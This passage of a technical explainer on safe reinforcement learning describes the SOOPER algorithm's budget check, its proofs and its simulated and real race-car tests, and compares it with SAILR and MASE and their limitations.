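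They also changed how the agent explores. It always maximises reward but must choose a policy that passes through a minimum amount of model uncertainty. If the most rewarding policy already meets this minimum, the agent doesn't have to explore further. When no safe policy can meet it, exploration ends because little is left to learn. In the pendulum task, this agent reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration. It stayed within its limits in every episode of the pendulum and cart tasks, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded them in both tasks.

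A larger test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a stack of tyres, making 60 control decisions a second. Because of delays in the sensors and motors, the controller needed several past measurements, 45 numbers in all, which is too many for a Gaussian process to handle easily. Vignola and colleagues instead used five neural networks, which they first trained on 25,000 recorded steps, or about seven minutes of driving, from a safe but slow policy.

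The car then learned for 75 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times. It improved on the original policy and stayed within its cost budget, while a version that averaged the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during learning. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres. The theorems don't apply here, because nothing ensures that at least one of the five networks is close to the truth.

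### A danger that is missing from the data

The dock robot has never driven on the steel plate from the earlier example. Suppose its real stopping distance there is 90 cm, but the longest of the five predictions is 80 cm. If the drop is 70 cm away, an agent that uses the longest prediction still refuses to drive onto the plate, even though all five networks underestimated the stopping distance. If the drop is 85 cm away, the same agent accepts the plan and falls. Disagreement among the networks protects the robot only if it is large enough, and data from concrete can't show how large it should be on steel.

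Engineers can test the networks on records they held back from training and widen the predicted range if the actual state falls outside it too often. This corrects overconfidence in familiar conditions but provides no evidence about a surface missing from the records.

Sometimes the networks don't disagree at all. A thin film of clear oil on the concrete may look exactly like a dry floor to the robot's camera, so the networks again agree on about 40 cm. No calculation based on that image can reveal the oil, though a sensor that detects wheel slip might. Networks can also agree on a wrong answer because they share gaps in their data, as Luo and colleagues found with their early cooling models.

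Learned costs cause a separate problem. Suppose someone leaves a glass vase on the dock, and the robot has learned its costs from records with no collisions. The five networks may disagree about where the vase will end up after a push, yet all predict a cost of zero, so taking the worst prediction still gives zero. If this robot explored as ActSafe does, it would seek out the vase, because it would expect to learn a lot from pushing it at no predicted cost. Wendl and colleagues' added penalty for uncertainty would discourage the push. Thomas and colleagues' method would also avoid it if people had listed broken glass as a violation and the model could predict the break.

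An agent that recognises its own uncertainty must still act. When too few plans look safe, SafeDreamer favours those with the lowest predicted cost, but those predictions come from the same model that the agent has reason to doubt.

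## Combining a cautious policy with prediction: a race car

An agent can switch to a policy that people already trust when its model's predictions are too uncertain. Recovery RL switches policies in a similar way, but there is no proof that its learned risk score is correct. Wendl and colleagues designed their uncertainty penalty for SOOPER, an algorithm that combines a cautious policy with a learned dynamics model. They proved that, under certain assumptions, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within a budget, and they tested it in simulation and on a remote-controlled race car.

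### Where the cautious policy comes from

The cautious policy, or prior policy, contains what people know before learning starts. It has to be safe but can be slow or clumsy at the task. Wendl and colleagues trained theirs in simulators or on recorded data.

A policy that barely meets its budget in a simulator may exceed it in reality, because no simulator is exact. For their simulated tests, the researchers therefore varied physical properties such as the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. They added a penalty to the cost wherever these variations changed the predictions, so the policy learned to avoid situations where the simulator's errors matter most.

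They trained a dynamics model on recorded data and then trained the policy inside that model. Penalties for model uncertainty kept the policy close to situations the data covered, and a Lagrange multiplier enforced the budget.

Errors in the simulator can still carry over to the cautious policy. Suppose the simulator predicts that the car needs 40 cm to stop, and engineers add 10 cm for error, so the policy brakes 50 cm before an obstacle. If the real floor is so slippery that the car needs 55 cm, it hits the obstacle. Driving data can reveal the mistake, but by then the car is already driving with no safer policy to fall back on. The 10 cm allowance has to come from outside the simulator, for example from measurements of the real car.

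### Checking the budget before every action

Before each action, the agent calculates

cost so far + γ^t · Q(s_t, a_t).

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and following the cautious policy from then on. The factor γ^t discounts costs that begin at step *t*, and the cost so far is discounted in the same way. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over until the episode ends.

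Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6 and γ^t is 0.8 (roughly its value after 22 steps if γ is 0.99). If the estimate is 4.5, the sum is 6 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 9.6, and the agent goes ahead. If it is 5.5, the sum is 10.4, and the cautious policy takes over.

The agent may take an action if it could still retreat afterwards without exceeding its safety limit. This lets it go to places that the cautious policy would avoid.

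To calculate Q, the agent follows the cautious policy in the average model and adds λ times the model uncertainty to the cost of every step. Suppose the estimate of 5.5 consists of 3 for predicted collisions and 2.5 for uncertainty. If new data reduce the uncertainty part to 1, the estimate falls to 4 and the sum to 9.2, so the agent can now take an action it previously had to refuse.

The proof requires a very large λ:

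λ = C · [γ / (1 − γ)] · (1 + √n) · β / σ,

where *n* is the number of state variables, β sets the width of the model's confidence range, σ is the size of the random disturbances, and C is the largest possible cost of a step (or a bound from the statistical model, if that is larger). With γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2, σ = 0.1 and C = 1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 6 to the estimated cost of a step that can really cost at most 1, so the agent would hand over control almost immediately. In a task where a cart had to swing up a pole, Wendl and colleagues tried several values of λ. Larger values made the agent more reliable at staying within budget, and smaller ones earned more reward.

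### Practising inside the model

The agent improves its own policy in simulated episodes, where exceeding the budget does no harm. Each episode ends when the real agent would hand control to the cautious policy. The agent then receives a single reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the total reward the cautious policy would have collected from there.

Suppose the cautious policy earns 5 points by taking a slow route, and discounting is negligible. A faster route earns 4 points before the check fails, and the cautious policy would earn another 3 from there. The total is 7, so the agent learns to prefer the faster route. If it later finds a route that earns 9 without a handover, it will prefer that one. If every handover instead brought a fixed 1-point penalty, the faster route would be worth 3, and the agent would go back to the slow one.

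Because the handover rule already accounts for the budget, the agent can train with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, without a Lagrange multiplier. Wendl and colleagues also tried letting the simulated episodes continue past the handover point. The agent then couldn't learn that it was triggering the cautious policy, and its costs stayed high in the cart task and a simulated car task. When episodes ended at the handover, handovers became rarer as training went on.

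The agent also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The bonus encourages it to look for higher rewards, as in other optimistic methods, and helps it widen its range of permitted actions. The best route may fail the budget check only because the model has too little data about it. The agent may then have to collect data by driving through nearby places that offer little reward.

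ActSafe does this in a separate phase, during which it ignores reward. SOOPER adds the bonus to the ordinary reward, so it can work on the task while it explores. But in the cart task, the agent explored too little when the bonus was small, and explored so much that it lost reward when the bonus was large.

### What the proofs guarantee

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within budget in every episode. The argument runs as follows:

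1. The cautious policy meets the budget from the start of the episode, so the agent can safely hand over control immediately.
2. If an action passes the check, the cost so far, the cost of the action and the expected cost of retreating afterwards add up to less than the budget. This holds for every model that the agent considers plausible.
3. At the next step, the agent either finds another action that passes or hands over control. Step 2 has already shown that it can afford to hand over.

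The second theorem concerns regret, the difference between the reward the best safe policy would earn and the reward the agent earns. The agent's total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average regret per episode approaches zero. For example, if the total grew with the square root of the number of episodes, 50 points of regret after 100 episodes would become 500 after 10,000, and the average would fall from 0.5 points to 0.05. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy, so its agent could earn very little while learning.

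The theorems rely on these assumptions:

- **Disturbances.** Random disturbances are independent, follow the same bell curve at every step and simply add to the next state.
- **Gradual change.** Small changes in state or action have limited effects on the next state, the reward and the cost, and people know those limits.
- **Regular dynamics.** The machine's behaviour is smooth enough for the chosen statistical model to learn, with a known limit on its irregularity.
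- **Valid uncertainty.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's confidence ranges contain the truth everywhere and in every episode.
- **A safe prior policy.** The cautious policy meets the budget in every model that is plausible at the start. It includes some randomness, and its expected future cost from any state is no higher than that of the best safe policy.
- **Some slack.** The best safe policy costs at least slightly less than the budget and also includes some randomness.

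The main proofs also treat the reward and cost functions as known, although Wendl and colleagues outline an extension to learned ones.

The condition on the cautious policy's future cost is hard to meet, because a policy can be safe when run from the start and still handle some unusual states badly. If the cautious policy fails this condition but meets the budget from the start, the agent still stays within budget. But the agent may miss the best safe policy, because it can find only policies that always let it switch back to the cautious policy without exceeding the budget.

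The regret theorem is also uninformative for short training runs. Its bound is proportional to Γ^(7/2) · √N, where N is the number of episodes and Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. The bound guarantees that the average regret approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N. It also contains a factor that grows exponentially as the cautious policy becomes less random. For two controls that range from −1 to 1 and a policy whose choices have a standard deviation of 0.5, this factor is about 9 million.

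### Tests in simulation

Wendl and colleagues first trained cautious policies in simulators with altered physics, then continued training in the unaltered simulators. The five tasks included swinging up a pole, making a humanoid robot walk and driving a race car. The car's first simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which is a realistic kind of error.

They compared SOOPER with three methods that started from the same cautious policies: SAILR, which also uses a fallback policy, and two methods that enforce a cost budget without guaranteeing safety during training. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning in all five tasks. On each task, it earned about as much reward as any other method that stayed within budget, or more. Each cost figure is an average over 128 runs, so some runs may have exceeded the budget.

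The agent also stayed within its cost budget, with no drop in performance, under disturbances that broke the theorem's first assumption. The researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to controls that ranged from −1 to 1, although the cautious policies had been trained without such errors.

In another version of the cart task, the agent saw only three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. The cautious policy had already learned to compress such images, and SOOPER's dynamics model predicted how the compressed images would change. The agent performed nearly as well as possible. On their project page, Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was the only method tested that met the constraint throughout learning.

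To test learning that starts from recorded data, the researchers collected 2 million steps from a Safety Gym task in which the Point robot drives to a series of goals. They trained a cautious policy on these data alone, then let each method continue learning in the task. SOOPER earned the most reward and stayed within the cost budget. These results include only the cost incurred during the later learning, not any incurred while collecting the data.

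The cautious policy can also help the agent learn, as another test shows. The researchers halved the radius of the goal, which made it harder to find. SOOPER used a cautious policy trained with the larger goal as both its starting point and its fallback. An agent with the same starting point but a fallback that only braked also stayed safe, but it learned more slowly. Agents that learned their own policy from scratch did not master the task within the 200 episodes available.

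### Learning on the real car

The real car had much the same task as the one in Vignola and colleagues' test. It had to reach a target behind tyres, making 60 control decisions a second. Its cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and SOOPER then improved that policy using data from the real car.

The researchers repeated the experiment five times. By the end of training, the car earned roughly twice as much reward as it had with the cautious policy, and the average cost stayed within the constraint throughout learning. They then tried another cautious policy, trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and again the car improved while staying within the constraint. The simulator-trained policy had driven the car during those recordings, so the second experiment still depended indirectly on the simulator.

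The cost of touching a tyre was again based on energy, so the car could touch a tyre and still satisfy the constraint. Contact at 2 metres a second had four times the cost of contact at 1 metre a second. This is reasonable for a toy car and soft tyres, but if the obstacles were people, any contact would have to count as a violation.

### Other ways to take over: SAILR and MASE

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduced SAILR, which limits the chance of ever entering an unsafe state. People must specify which states are unsafe, and the proof assumes that the agent can't return to safety after entering one. People must also supply a backup policy that is safe from the start of an episode, and an estimate of how risky each action is if the backup policy takes over afterwards.

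SAILR switches to the backup policy only if the agent's proposed action is riskier than the backup policy's action by more than a set tolerance. Suppose the chance of an accident is 20% if the backup policy takes over now, and 20.5% if it takes over after the agent's proposed action. A rule that limited the total risk to 10%, like Recovery RL's, would switch policies even though switching would hardly help. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, SAILR lets the agent take its proposed action.

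However, small differences in risk can accumulate. Under the theorem, a tolerance of η can increase the overall risk by as much as η / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a tolerance of 1 percentage point could add 100 points, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. Limiting the increase to 1 point would require a tolerance of 0.01 points.

During training, a takeover ends the episode and gives the agent a penalty of 1 point. Wagener and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is nearly as safe as the backup policy even without the takeover rule, if the tolerance is small and training finds a nearly optimal policy. SOOPER's safety theorem covers the agent only while the handover rule is active.

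The reward that SAILR may lose depends on how often the best policy would trigger a takeover. With γ at 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, the largest possible total is 100. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, the theorem allows a loss of up to 20 points, plus any shortfall from imperfect training. Wendl and colleagues object that nothing ensures this chance falls as the agent learns.

MASE, from *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023), enforces a limit on cost at every step. It requires a range for each action's cost, and all the ranges must contain the true costs with high probability. The agent may take an action only if the top of that action's range is within the limit.

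If no action passes, the agent makes an emergency stop and returns to the start. It also receives a penalty, which is larger when the cost estimates are more certain. The penalties are therefore mild early in training, when many stops may be unnecessary. Wachi and colleagues prove that these penalties don't change the best policy, assuming that this policy always stays a fixed margin below the limit and that the agent eventually estimates costs accurately enough.

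The same method can enforce a budget for a whole episode by setting each step's limit to the remaining budget. In two Safety Gym tasks, MASE kept every episode within a budget of 20, which is stricter than keeping the average within budget. CPO and a Lagrangian method repeatedly exceeded the budget but earned more reward in the end. Wachi and colleagues suspect that unnecessary stops kept MASE from exploring enough.

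The emergency stop makes it much easier to keep MASE safe, because the agent never has to find a way back from danger. A simulator can provide this stop by restarting the episode, but a fast car keeps moving after its brakes engage. Wendl and colleagues object that the stop can effectively "stop time" in any state. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that stops may be too expensive where people have to intervene, and suggest learning a reset policy, as Eysenbach and colleagues did.

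| | SOOPER | SAILR | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Average total cost of an episode | Chance of entering an unsafe state | Cost at every step |
| Way out of danger | Cautious policy that meets the budget | Backup policy that is safe from the start | Emergency stop that works anywhere |
| What it has to estimate | How the machine moves | How much riskier an action is than the backup policy's | The cost of each action |

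### Averages, resets and estimated uncertainty

SOOPER's check combines the actual cost so far with an average of future costs. In the earlier example, a cost so far of 6 and an estimated future cost of 4.5 passed the check. The 4.5 could be the average of a 90% chance of no further cost and a 10% chance of a cost of 45. One in ten such episodes would end with a total of 6 + 0.8 × 45 = 42, more than four times the budget. Wendl and colleagues list stricter limits on particular states as future work.

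Discounting also weakens the guarantee for long episodes. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start. The experimental results are total costs without discounting, which measure the damage better, but the theorem does not cover them.

The method also depends on resetting between episodes, because once the cautious policy takes over, it keeps control until the episode ends. A delivery robot that ran continuously would remain under the cautious policy after the first handover, so it might never improve. Returning control whenever the danger seemed to have passed would require a different proof. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets as an open problem.

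On the real car and in the simulated tasks, the agent estimated uncertainty from disagreement among neural networks instead of using the proved uncertainty ranges. It also learned the reward and cost from data. This worked in the conditions tested, but as with the dock robot on the steel plate, all the networks may underestimate a danger, and the cautious policy may then take over too late.
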